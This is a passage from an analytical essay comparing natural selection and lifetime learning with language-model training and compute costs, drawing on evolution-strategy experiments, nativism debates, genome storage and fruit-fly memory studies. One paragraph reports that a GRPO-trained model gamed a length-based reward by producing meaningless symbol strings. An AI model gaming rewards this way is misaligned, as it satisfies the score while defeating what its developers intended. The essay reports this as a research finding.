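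Grimmer describes an extreme case in which the simulation follows single individuals, each one random mutation away from its parent. No selection takes place within such a lineage, so it wanders randomly. A tiny fraction of lineages happen to reach high fitness, and their descendants come to dominate. This simulation accurately describes the same population as a gradient-based one, but Grimmer recommends gradients because they find the successful lineages without simulating trillions of failures. In nature, those failures are organisms that lived and died, so the number of generations evolution took is a poor guide to the number of gradient steps, or the amount of compute, needed to reach a similar result.

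### Training language models by evolution strategies

One experiment seems to contradict this account of the cost. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with up to 8 billion weights by random variation, using only 30 variants per step. An evolution strategy of this kind works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
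2. Let every copy answer the same questions, and score the answers.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero, which makes below-average scores negative.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average the results and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

The method needs no backpropagation, which saves memory. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more variants for models with at most a few million weights.

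The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by calculating 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of RL. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with their method and with the better of the two RL methods.

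| Model | Before training | Best RL result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven models, with an average gain of 36.4 percentage points against 21.4 for the better RL method. It usually matched RL's performance with less than a fifth as many evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the RL settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, so careless tuning of RL is unlikely to explain the result.

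This success is partly explained by the fact that the comparison was with RL rather than pretraining. In pretraining, backpropagation can calculate exactly how each weight affects the probability of the next token. A Countdown score arrives only after a complete answer, and it doesn't change smoothly with the weights. RL does use backpropagation, but only to make an answer that the model has tried more or less likely, and it still has to discover by trial which answers to favor. Both methods therefore estimate a gradient from random trials, and backpropagation loses much of the advantage it has in pretraining. An evolution strategy also only has to run the model, which takes about a quarter of the operations that RL uses per token.

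The two methods also differ in where they use randomness. RL makes a random choice at every token, and in a long answer it is hard to know which choice mattered. An evolution strategy randomly changes each copy's weights once, and the copy then answers without further random choices. Qiu and colleagues think this gives a steadier signal. It may also help weak models. The smallest model at first solved only one puzzle in a thousand, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce, but changing the weights directly might produce a copy that does better.

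None of this explains how 30 variants can be enough for billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the task may depend on far fewer directions than the model has weights, a property called low intrinsic dimension, but they didn't test this. If only 100 combinations of weights affected the score, noise in the other directions would do no harm, and by the same reasoning as before, about four steps of 30 trials would achieve as much as one exact gradient step. Kucharavy and colleagues doubt that the number of important directions is all that matters, because a network's resistance to errors depends on redundant weights.

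Low intrinsic dimension is more plausible here because the models had already been pretrained. They could do arithmetic and follow instructions, so a modest adjustment may have been enough to apply those abilities to a puzzle. In this respect the experiment resembles adaptation in organisms that already work well, as when a fish population adjusts to warmer water, rather than the evolution of a nervous system from scratch.

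In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the original model. With the evolution strategy, it didn't learn to do this, even without the penalty. The researchers' explanation is that the evolution strategy improves the average score of many models with slightly different weights, so a trick that stops working after a slight change to the weights adds little to that average. Selection in a population favors broad peaks in the same way, and this difference from gradient descent disappears from the proofs when they assume infinitely small mutations.

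The experiment shows that selection can be useful in the later stages of training, where developers have only a score to work with. It doesn't show that selection could replace backpropagation in pretraining, where every token provides an exact gradient for about the compute of three forward passes.

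## Whether evolution passes on knowledge or a way of learning

The equations of selection and gradient descent don't specify what each process passes on. Evolution may mainly pass on a way of learning, in which case pretraining resembles evolution only in making a model better at learning, and the facts the model stores correspond to what people learn during their lives. But if evolution also passes on a lot of knowledge, the knowledge in a model's weights has a counterpart in the genes as well, and the resemblance is closer.

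### The dispute over innate knowledge

Steven Byrnes believes evolution mostly supplies a learning algorithm, but he also accepts that a good deal of behaviour is inborn. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts out producing useless signals and becomes useful only through learning. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, works from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run.

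In his answer to CuriousApe11, Byrnes contrasts his view with that of Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who are nativists: they think much of the mind's content is inborn. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) describe the mind as a collection of specialized machines that natural selection designed to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers. They reject the idea that a few general processes, such as learning and imitation, draw all of the mind's content from outside. Like the psychologist William James, they think people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. People tend to overlook these instincts because they work so smoothly. For example, hardly anyone wonders why dung smells disgusting, even though the smell attracts female dung flies, which lay their eggs in it. A human ancestor who liked the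 smell would have been ill more often and left fewer children.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, call natural selection a second route to knowledge, one that doesn't depend on an individual's experience. If a mutation makes a brain develop a correct expectation about the world, its carriers have an advantage over animals that must consider every possibility, so the expectation spreads. Animals of many species know things that their own experience doesn't show them or leaves uncertain. On this account, evolution stores regularities of the world in advance, much as pretraining does.

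Both sides agree that learning depends on something innate. Pinker (2013), in *Language, cognition, and human nature*, accepts that learning matters but argues that nobody can explain it without identifying the innate mechanisms that make it possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language*, all parties also accept that something special about humans lets them, and no other species, learn a natural language. The learning algorithm Byrnes describes is itself innate. The two sides still disagree about whether the innate part contains information on particular subjects, such as faces, predators or grammar.

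The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a perfectly general learning mechanism could be born knowing a lot. Tooby and colleagues found this baffling. They wouldn't call a learner general if it already knew that there are two sexes and that it should avoid other people's open sores, because it would be better prepared for a world where these things are true than for one where they aren't. A pretrained language model looks much like the learner Fodor had in mind. It uses the same procedure for chemistry and gossip, and it starts every conversation knowing a lot about both. By Tooby and colleagues' standard it isn't general, since it would do worse in a world where chemistry was different. Under either definition, the example shows that one system can have both broad learning ability and a large store of knowledge, so evidence that evolution supplied one isn't evidence that it failed to supply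 the other.

*The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* accepts that evolution produced many special-purpose learning devices, but argues that it also produced general ones, which can serve evolutionary goals by forming new and unplanned associations. Cosmides and Tooby, by contrast, argue that natural selection can produce circuits only for problems that came up repeatedly in a species' history and affected reproduction. In their view, people can learn maths or drive a car because circuits that evolved for older problems happen to work for these too.

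An older argument for nativism came from AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* reports that early programs without much built-in knowledge of a subject couldn't solve even the easiest problems in it. Language models have overturned the general form of this argument, because they start from random weights and still learn to write, translate and program. But they need far more words than a child hears, so nativists can still argue that children need inborn knowledge to learn from so few.

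### The newborn zebra

Karpathy's newborn zebra is a useful test case because it has almost no time to learn before it runs, so evolution must have supplied the skill nearly complete. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy added that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. If so, a foal's steadier gallop a week later may come as much from growth as from practice.

The newborn zebra's ability to run shows that evolution passes on more than a learning rule. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, because the running might depend on inborn circuits in the brainstem, while the cortex has yet to learn anything useful. The zebra would then be evidence about one part of the brain, and the cortex would be the better counterpart of a network that starts from random weights. An inborn behaviour may also need learning. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born knowing what a good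 song sounds like but not how to sing it. The bird would find the right movements by trial and error, and every member of the species would end up with much the same song.

The zebra is weaker evidence about humans, because human babies take about a year to walk. In Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimates that people spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do. But he also thinks people are born with circuits primed to learn language, and that these circuits make learning it much easier.

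Selection can build up knowledge only if it remains useful over many generations. Zebras can inherit the ability to run because the ground, gravity and lions have stayed much the same for a very long time. Pretraining doesn't have this restriction, so a model learns English grammar along with the result of last year's election. Even if the nativists are right about people, only the lasting part of what a model learns in pretraining resembles what evolution passes on.

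### What the genome and the weights can store

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel gave the figure as three gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took a byte. The language model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which at 16 bits each occupy 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the genome.

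The genome is too small to specify every synapse separately, which is one reason Patel sees evolution as supplying a learning algorithm. Karpathy replied that evolution must have produced some "miraculous compression", since the zebra's skill is somehow inherited.

The genome is too small to hold a complete wiring list, but it could still hold a lot of innate knowledge. As plain text, 0.75 gigabytes would hold about 125 million words. If only 1% of that space were available for knowledge of the world, it could hold over a million words, about as many as a dozen novels. Genes don't store knowledge as text, and they have a whole body to build, so this is only an upper limit. It is far above the few thousand bits that Byrnes thinks would be enough to specify how the cortex is arranged. The genome's size is therefore compatible with either side of the dispute.

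Patel also compared how much a model stores for each token it reads in training and in use. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for

70 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token,

which agrees with Patel's figure of 0.07. When the finished model reads a text, it also keeps a working memory, called the key-value cache, so that later tokens can draw on earlier ones. For every token, each of the model's 80 layers saves 8 "keys" and 8 "values", which are lists of 128 numbers. That makes

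80 × 16 × 128 = 163,840 numbers,

or 320 kilobytes at two bytes each. Patel's second figure is therefore right too, and the working memory takes up about 35 million times as much space per token as the weights do.

These figures measure storage rather than knowledge. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify which one has appeared. The model computes the 2.6 million bits in the cache from those 17 bits, the weights and the earlier text. If a developer deletes the cache but keeps the text, the model can compute it again. The figure for the weights is an average over very different cases. A famous speech that appears on thousands of websites may leave an almost exact copy in the weights, while most pages leave hardly any trace of their own.

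The difference in storage helps explain why users get much better answers about a book when they supply the relevant chapter. Karpathy said that a model's answers are only roughly correct if it relies on its weights, which he compares to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. But people also remember an open page better than one they read last year, and both memories come from lifetime learning, so the contrast between weights and working memory doesn't show that the weights correspond to genes.

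### A hundred thousand years of speech

Language models use far more language than a child does, but the comparison changes if one also counts what the child's ancestors heard. Grimmer imagines an unbroken line of parents and children going back 100,000 years, each taking in about 20,000 words a day. The total is

20,000 × 365 × 100,000 = 730 billion words.

The table's figure for the child is the word limit set by the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would reach that limit at about age 14. The figures for models assume three words for every four tokens.

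| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|
| A child (BabyLM limit) | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Grimmer's line of ancestors | 730 billion | 7,300 |
| Llama 3 (15 trillion tokens) | 11 trillion | 110,000 |

Grimmer calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models began to succeed just as their training data reached this evolutionary scale. The comparison shows that counting only the child's own words is unfair if evolution prepared the child for language, but it can't show how much evolution learned from the other 730 billion words.

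Genes don't record what people hear. At 20 years per generation, a line of ancestors going back 100,000 years contains 5,000 people, who each heard about 146 million words, or 730 billion in total. Those words could affect later genes only by changing how many children people had. Pretraining, by contrast, gets a separate error signal from every token. Haldane's limit of one gene replacement every 300 generations would allow only about 17 replacements in 5,000 generations. His limit looks too low, but even 100 times as many replacements could record very little of those 730 billion words.

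The total also counts only one ancestor in each generation, although selection works by comparing many people. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped hearing, vision and social behaviour before anyone spoke. Dividing the genome's 6 billion bits by 730 billion words gives 0.008 bits per word, but this can't be meaningfully compared with Patel's figure for Llama 3, because most of the genome is much older than speech.

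Vocabulary also changes too quickly for selection to act on it. In one of Grimmer's examples, one generation has to learn German and the next has to learn English. A gene that supplied German words would have helped only the parents, while a tendency to listen to voices, or to guess that a new word refers to whatever the speaker is looking at, would have helped both generations. For language, then, evolution probably passed on something much closer to a way of learning than to the contents of a pretraining set.

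Other abilities may be different. Grimmer describes a species of bird whose predators change from one generation to the next. One generation must spot alligators in murky water, and the next must spot brown snakes on red earth. Selection can improve the birds' chances by changing either the state in which their brains start or the rule by which they learn:

- The starting state might include the ability to detect edges, to separate an object from its background, and to tell threats in the sky from threats on land or in water. These help against any predator.
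- The learning rule might become better at finding associations of any kind. It might also make some connections hard to change, so that experience doesn't erase useful inborn structure, or speed up learning at particular ages.

A change to the learning rule can therefore serve a nativist purpose, if it guides every bird towards the same result. Grimmer concludes that the kind of change selection favours depends on the environment. If the predators never changed, the birds could simply inherit the ability to recognize them. Some anthropologists think that human intelligence evolved largely to cope with a changing environment, which would have favoured general learning.

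Pretraining favors both stored knowledge and an ability to learn. English grammar is the same in millions of documents, so storing it in the weights lowers the loss. Other details are new in each document, and for these the model lowers the loss by learning quickly. The balance between the two therefore depends on how much the documents have in common.

### Evolving a network's starting weights

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested what selection builds when it rewards performance after learning. Their procedure works as follows:

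1. Start with a population of networks that have different weights.
2. Train each network briefly by gradient descent, then score it.
3. Pick parents from among the best scorers and restore the weights they had before training.
4. Copy those weights with small random changes to make the next generation.

Learning affects how many descendants a network has, but the descendants don't inherit what it learned. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

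One task was to keep a pole upright on a moving platform, scoring one point per time step up to a maximum of 1,000. Gradient descent alone and selection alone both produced networks that reached 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined procedure, the networks averaged about 5, no better than an untrained network, which scored about 7. Midler and Pan Vazquez nevertheless found signs of hidden preparation, because the evolved networks had a slight tendency to push in the same direction as successful ones. In one comparison, an evolved network agreed with a network trained by gradient descent in 56% of situations, compared with 50% for an untrained network.

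A task about eight plants and animals gave a clearer result. Networks had to learn, for example, that a canary can sing and fly. Their error didn't fall at all over 4,000 generations. But with longer training, the evolved networks needed only 148 passes through the data to get more than 99% of the answers right, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved. Selection had made learning almost 11 times faster without making the networks any better before they learned.

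The search took 40 million passes through the data, since each of its 4,000 generations had 100 networks and each network made 100 passes. Its result saves a later learner about 1,450 passes, so the search would save computation overall only after some 28,000 learners had used the result.

If this happens in animals too, a newborn's helplessness is poor evidence that it has inherited little. Its brain could contain a lot of useful structure that has no visible effect until learning begins. Evolution can supply a finished skill, as it does in the zebra, but it can also supply preparation for learning that no test at birth would reveal, as it does in these networks.

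The experiment doesn't establish whether that preparation was knowledge or a better way of learning. eLife published the paper in 2026 with two public reviews, and one reviewer objected that the networks had evolved on a single problem. Real evolution prepares animals for a range of survival tasks, so the reviewer proposed evolving networks on many tasks and then testing how quickly they learn one. In Midler and Pan Vazquez's experiment, every generation met the same eight plants and animals, so selection could have stored information about them in the starting weights. The reviewer also asked for a comparison in which brief training and random changes alternate without selection, to measure how much selection contributed. Finally, the networks inherited every weight, which the reviewer thought implausible as a mechanism for evolution.

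The other reviewer pointed out that researchers had already used very similar methods, including an evolutionary form of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). This reviewer also noticed that the evolved networks had only 100 passes to learn during evolution, fewer than they needed to master the task, so the results might depend heavily on that limit. The reviewer guessed that the evolved networks learned faster because selection had made their internal responses to the eight items very different from one another. Gradient descent then only had to attach the right attributes to items that were already easy to tell apart. If so, the evolved networks started with part of the task already solved rather than with a better way of learning.

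MAML networks provide similar evidence, because they succeeded with almost no inner-loop learning. Researchers froze every layer except the last, which turns features into labels, while a network learned to tell unfamiliar kinds of object apart. The network evidently already had useful features, such as detectors for fur or wheels, and could apply them to the new pictures without changing them. Most of MAML's benefit on these tasks therefore came from reused features, even though its designers built it to produce fast learners. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, and reuse would presumably help less if they had little in common.

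This result makes it harder to separate knowledge from a way of learning. A chemist learns a new reaction faster than a beginner does, possibly because of what the chemist already knows. A pretrained model that learns a new task from a few examples may likewise be relying on features it acquired in pretraining. It may also have a learning procedure, since experiments on in-context learning show that gradient descent can produce one in a small network.

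Grimmer proposes a change to the BabyLM Challenge that could help separate inherited knowledge from an inherited way of learning. Developers could use an evolutionary amount of data in the outer loop, and the data limit would apply only to the inner loop, in which the system has to learn a language it has never seen. For a pretrained model, the equivalent test would be to leave one language out of pretraining and then count how many words of text the model needs to learn it. The missing language would have to be unlike the others, because a model that knew Spanish could learn Portuguese from very little text without being good at learning languages in general.

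## How each view assigns biological costs to training and inference compute

A pretrained model may resemble a newborn, an educated adult or no animal at all. The view we take determines which of the model's computations correspond to an animal's biological costs. If a crow learns to use a tool in ten attempts, that might be evidence about how well a model should learn from its input, or about how much data a developer should need to train it. The table matches the three biological costs to kinds of compute under each view.

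| Biological cost | Gradient descent as natural selection | Gradient descent as lifetime learning | Pretraining in between | No counterpart in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost | Training compute | The developers' research programme | Partly training compute, partly research | None |
| Learning cost | Inference compute, for reading the context | Training compute | Partly training compute, partly reading the context | None |
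| Running cost | Inference compute, for generating output | Inference compute | Inference compute | None |

### How the costs fall under each view

If gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the many steps that produce a model's weights correspond to evolution's search, so that search counts as training compute. Buckman likewise describes pretraining as expensive and time-consuming. An animal then has to learn and use what it has learned. On this view, a model does both after training, learning by reading its context and acting by generating an answer. Both count as inference compute, and each takes about 2*N* operations per token.

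If gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, then learning cost corresponds to training compute. Running cost corresponds to inference compute, because running the finished model is like an adult using an educated brain. Evolution's search produced the genome, and the genome's counterpart in Byrnes's table is the code, so search cost corresponds to the work of writing that code, including the engineers' time and the ideas that failed.

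Much of this research consists of training experimental models, which uses a good deal of compute separate from the final run. If a company trained 1,000 experimental models, each with a thousandth of the final run's compute, the experiments would use as much compute in total as the final run. The estimate of 6*ND* for the finished model would not include the experiments.

On the intermediate view, pretraining does some of evolution's work, so part of the search cost counts as training compute. The rest counts as research, because developers still choose the network's architecture and learning rule. The learning cost is also split, between training and inference. A lawyer spends years studying the law and then perhaps a week on the details of a case, whereas a model learns the law in training and the case from documents in its context. Amodei's scale doesn't specify how large each share is.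 He told Patel that inference is the only obstacle to longer contexts, so any learning that developers move from training into the context would add to inference compute.

If pretraining has no counterpart in biology, an analogy can't fill any of the table's cells. A developer then can't use the crow's ten attempts to estimate how much compute a model needs, and has to measure models instead. The estimates of 6*N* and 2*N* operations per token still hold, since they come from counting multiplications and additions.

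All three analogies match inference compute to the resources a brain uses to run, partly because both are defined by use. But a model also runs during training, where the forward pass accounts for 2*N* of the 6*N* operations per token, or about a third of the compute. This third corresponds to the lives of the finished model's ancestors if each training document is like one lifetime, or to a child using its brain while learning if training is like childhood. RL adds to the compute spent running the model during training, because the model has to generate its attempts.

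The table counts these operations as training because it compares the finished model with a living adult. With that restriction, running cost is assigned the same way under every analogy, and the choice of analogy mainly changes where learning cost and search cost are assigned.

### How far learning cost moves

The model in the earlier example has 100 billion weights, and training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a user now gives it a million tokens to read, such as the complete records of a large engineering project. Leaving out the operations that relate tokens to one another, reading them takes

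2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Training took 30 million times as much compute as inference. The resources an animal uses to learn should be compared with inference compute if gradient descent is like natural selection, and with training compute if it is like lifetime learning.

At this length, the omitted operations are no longer small. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, they would be nearly seven times the basic estimate for a model of GPT-3's dimensions, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 4 million. A longer context would narrow it further. But even if the model could read 200 million tokens, which is Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood, the basic estimate would be only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/150,000 of the training compute.

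The gap is between one training run and one context, and a company's total compute use may look quite different. After 30 million users have each supplied a million tokens, the model has processed 30 trillion tokens, and the company has used as much compute on reading as on training. Animals can't spread the compute used for learning in this way, because one animal can't copy what it has learned into another's brain. Anyone who compares training with childhood therefore has to decide whether to count the whole run, which produces every copy of the model, or only one user's share of it.

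### When a cost transfers without its pressure

Matching a biological cost with a kind of compute doesn't show that there is pressure to reduce that compute. The cost must pass the two-part test for cost pressure: it has to vary between candidates and lower their scores. An argument that training will make models economical because evolution made brains economical must therefore show that the pressures match as well as the costs.

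The amount of search evolution needed to find a gene variant doesn't affect how strongly selection favors it. Suppose two variants each raise an animal's chance of survival by 1%. One arose through a single mutation, and the other needed three mutations that took 10,000 generations to come together. Once the two are equally common, they spread equally fast, because selection acts on differences between animals in survival and reproduction.

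Training compute fails this test in gradient descent for the same reason. A gradient step depends on the current weights and the current loss, not on how many steps came before it. If a network reached the same weights after 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations, its loss would be the same either way.

The amount of search evolution does can therefore correspond to training compute even if there is no pressure to reduce either. We also can't treat evolution's enormous number of generations as an estimate of the least search that could produce a brain, because nothing in the process ordinarily favors a shorter search.

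### Haldane's cost of selection

Haldane's cost of selection looks like an exception, because it counts the deaths required for one gene variant to replace another in a population. For the simplest case, in which each organism has one copy of every gene, Matheson and colleagues put the number of selective deaths at about −ln *p*₀ times the population size, where *p*₀ is the new variant's starting frequency. A variant that starts at one in 10,000 requires deaths equal to 9.2 times the population size, and one that starts at one in 100 requires 4.6 times.

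Some variants need more deaths than others to replace the old one, but this doesn't count against them. Selection removes the old variant through the deaths of animals that lack the better one, and these animals die because they are worse at surviving.

They could still matter to the population as a whole, which can lose only as many members as it can replace. The biologists Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each calculated the shortest average interval between replacements as

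−ln *p*₀ / ln *k* generations,

where *k* is the number of offspring per adult that are left after deaths from other causes. If *p*₀ is one in 10,000 and *k* is 1.1, the interval is 97 generations. If *k* is 2, it is only 13.

Nei and Felsenstein interpreted the limit differently. In Nei's version, the population stays the same size, so the limit slows adaptation but doesn't threaten survival. In Felsenstein's version, the environment keeps getting worse, and a population that can't produce enough offspring to keep up goes extinct. *The cost of natural selection revisited* (Nunney, 2003) also starts from a changing environment in which organisms must keep adapting or die out.

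In Felsenstein's version, the deaths that evolutionary search requires affect which populations survive. A population in which useful variants are already fairly common needs fewer deaths to adapt, so it may outlast one that has to start with rare mutations. Extinction then favours populations that can adapt quickly.

### Selection for faster adaptation

Biologists call the capacity to adapt *evolvability*, and experiments on bacteria show that selection can favour it. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived bacteria that had been frozen 500 generations into a long-running experiment. They compared two clones carrying mutations that later took over the population with two clones of a kind that later died out. At generation 500, the first pair were 6.3% less fit than the second, and would have been eliminated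 in about 350 more generations if that gap had stayed the same.

To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers restarted evolution ten times from each clone. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers'. The losers had improved faster early on, but one of their mutations had made a later, highly beneficial mutation almost useless to them. This made further improvements harder to find, and they eventually lost the competition as a result.

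Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made the penalty for slow search explicit in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*. Their bacteria had to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between a form that builds a mat on the surface of a liquid and a form that doesn't. Each of four populations contained eight lineages. If a lineage failed to produce the required form within a set time, it went extinct and a successful lineage replaced it.

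In one population, a short stretch of DNA in a single gene began to repeat itself. The repeats caused more copying errors, eventually raising the mutation rate at that spot about 10,000-fold, which let the bacteria switch the gene on and off easily. The extinction rate per switch fell from 26% to 10%. Two other populations adapted by losing some of their ability to repair DNA, which made mutations at least 300 times as common throughout the genome, and the fourth population died out.

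Search time met both parts of the test here, because it differed between lineages and those that took too long were eliminated. But the researchers had imposed a deadline and repeatedly presented the same two challenges, so the experiment shows that selection on search time is possible, but not how common it is in nature. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found a similar pair of solutions in self-replicating computer programs. Some changes in how mutations affected the programs helped them readapt to environments they had encountered before, while higher mutation rates helped them adapt to new ones.

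High evolvability doesn't prove that selection favoured it. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) ran simulations in which evolvability rose without any pressure to adapt. Organisms with more varied offspring spread faster through the range of possible forms. They are also more likely to drift into unoccupied niches and found populations there, which can be enough to make them common.

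Even where selection favours evolvability, it rewards a short search for the next adaptation. Barnett and colleagues' bacteria survived because they could find the next mutation in time, regardless of the years of searching that had produced them. The closest counterpart in machine learning is an outer loop such as MAML's. A developer would create a similar pressure by training several models and keeping whichever needed the least further training to learn a new task. Ordinary pretraining doesn't include such a comparison.

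### Pressure on training compute

Gradient descent may also have an exception. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) studies a small one-layer model that can either memorize its training examples or learn a general way of using its context. It proposes that separate parts of the network develop these abilities. Under this theory, once one part has reduced the loss, less error remains to drive the other part's learning, so the outcome depends on which learns faster.

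Learning speed therefore affects which solution training finds. This could disadvantage a solution that takes many steps to develop, much as early gains nearly let the less evolvable bacteria win. But it doesn't reduce total training compute, because training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations whichever solution it finds. The theory also comes from a model much simpler than those developers release.

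Adding an outer loop doesn't necessarily create pressure to use less compute either. In one example Frank discusses, each network learns through a fixed number of rounds of gradient descent before the outer process evaluates it. Networks that learn faster score better because they reach a lower loss in those rounds. But all of them use the same amount of compute, so the outer process can't favour those that use less.

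Developers can compare training methods by how much compute they need. If two versions of the training code produce equally good models and one needs half the operations, a company with a limited budget has an obvious reason to keep the more efficient version. This puts selection pressure on the code, because developers compare versions of it, while gradient descent compares nearby settings of the weights.

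Training compute has a closer biological counterpart when pretraining is compared with lifetime learning than when it is compared with natural selection. On the lifetime view, evolution shaped how brains learn under pressure from the cost of learning, much as developers shape training code under pressure from training compute. The match is incomplete because an animal's learning cost includes the danger of dying while unskilled, whereas a network can make billions of wrong predictions in training and the developer loses only time and compute.

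### Pressure on learning from context

If learning from context corresponds to lifetime learning, the pressure to learn efficiently must come from training. Pretraining does favour models that need fewer tokens to recognize a pattern. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* by showing that the next-token loss equals the length of a compressed message.

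The message encodes each item in a series using a model that has learned from all the earlier items. A learner that needs fewer items to learn therefore produces a shorter message, but the length doesn't depend on how many operations the learner used.

Elmoznino and colleagues require the learner to run quickly because training has to run it on many different sets of data. Their sequence models are fast enough because of their design, which developers choose before training starts.

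They also argue that minimizing the loss favours simple explanations of the context. In their theory, an explanation is simple if a short program can produce it, even if that program takes a long time to run. For example, a few lines of code can factor a large number by trying every possible divisor, but much faster methods need longer programs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) similarly describes transformers as balancing lower loss against complexity, which is also different from the number of operations. In its experiments, widening part of the network weakened the preference for the simpler solution and made memorization more likely.

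The number of operations could hardly influence the loss, because it barely changes with the weights. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes imagines two computers running models of the same design, one trained on English words and the other on image pixels. Their processors would carry out nearly the same instructions in the same order, but with different numbers.

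Animals can benefit both from needing less experience and from using less energy to learn from it, whereas pretraining rewards a model only for needing fewer tokens. Only part of the evolutionary pressure to learn efficiently therefore carries over to pretraining.

The same fixed number of operations limits the pressure on a model to use less compute when it runs, though it can still waste some of those operations. Operations used for one chain of reasoning are unavailable for another. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith suggests that this tradeoff may matter more early in training, when the model is weak and a little extra capacity would help it more. This would favour better use of the available operations without reducing the compute needed to run the model. Once a model writes out its reasoning, the number of tokens can vary between answers, and developers can penalize long ones.

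### Brains that learn while they run

The distinction between learning costs and running costs is only approximate in animals. Byrnes gives the example of someone who believes that demand falls as prices rise, then reads that many studies find no loss of jobs from a minimum wage, and has to work out how both could be true. He argues that a brain does this by the same process whether the person is studying economics or answering a question about it, and that the new understanding is available afterwards. A language model whose weights are frozen after training would rely on gradient descent while studying and only on its activations while answering.

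The brain therefore uses the same energy for learning and thinking, which makes the two amounts hard to separate. Comparing its energy use with that of an otherwise identical brain that had stopped learning would not cleanly isolate the energy used for learning, because the second brain would soon lose track of a conversation and would no longer be doing the same job.

A model's compute can also serve both training and inference. *Nested Learning* treats pretraining as a form of in-context learning with the entire training set as the context. On this account, a model is always learning in some sense, and training and use are separate because what the model learns from its context doesn't pass into its more lasting memory. Developers could design a model without that separation.

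If the model with 100 billion weights took gradient steps on the million tokens it was reading, it would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations instead of 2 × 10¹⁷. The extra 4 × 10¹⁷ would count as training compute because they would be used to change the weights. The original 2 × 10¹⁷ would count as both training and inference compute because they would help produce the user's answer and also provide the values needed to calculate the gradients.

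Whether a brain's energy use needs to be split into learning and running costs depends on the analogy. If gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, both costs count as inference compute, so the brain's total energy use can be compared with inference directly. If gradient descent corresponds to lifetime learning, the learning cost counts as training compute and the running cost as inference compute, so the total has to be divided before it can be compared with either.

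## What the biological costs of learning say about training compute

If training a model is like an animal's learning, the burden learning places on animals is evidence about training compute. Biologists have measured this burden most directly in fruit flies, which they can train, starve and breed in large numbers. The experiments show that lasting memories require energy, and some suggest that selection acts on the burden of learning. Whether anything similar acts on training compute depends on who compares different ways of learning.

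### The price of a lasting memory

Fruit flies can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. If they rest between rounds of training, they form a long-term memory, which requires their cells to make new proteins. Without the rests, they form a less stable memory that needs no new protein. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, used this difference to measure how forming a memory affects survival. They trained flies in one way or the other and then exposed them to extreme stress, which Fagan (2005), reporting on the work, describes as a complete lack of food and water. Flies with new long-term memories died about 4 hours (19%) sooner than control flies, while flies with the less stable memory survived as long as the controls.

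A well-fed fly can eat to make up for the energy it uses in learning. *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (Plaçais, De Tredern and colleagues, 2017) reports that flies double their sugar intake early in forming a long-term memory. *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (ESPCI Paris) describes a 2026 experiment that helps explain this. Spaced training briefly reactivates a sugar sensor in the fly's brain that is normally silent after a meal, so the brain behaves as if the fly were hungry. Flies that get no food at the right moment form weaker long-term memories.

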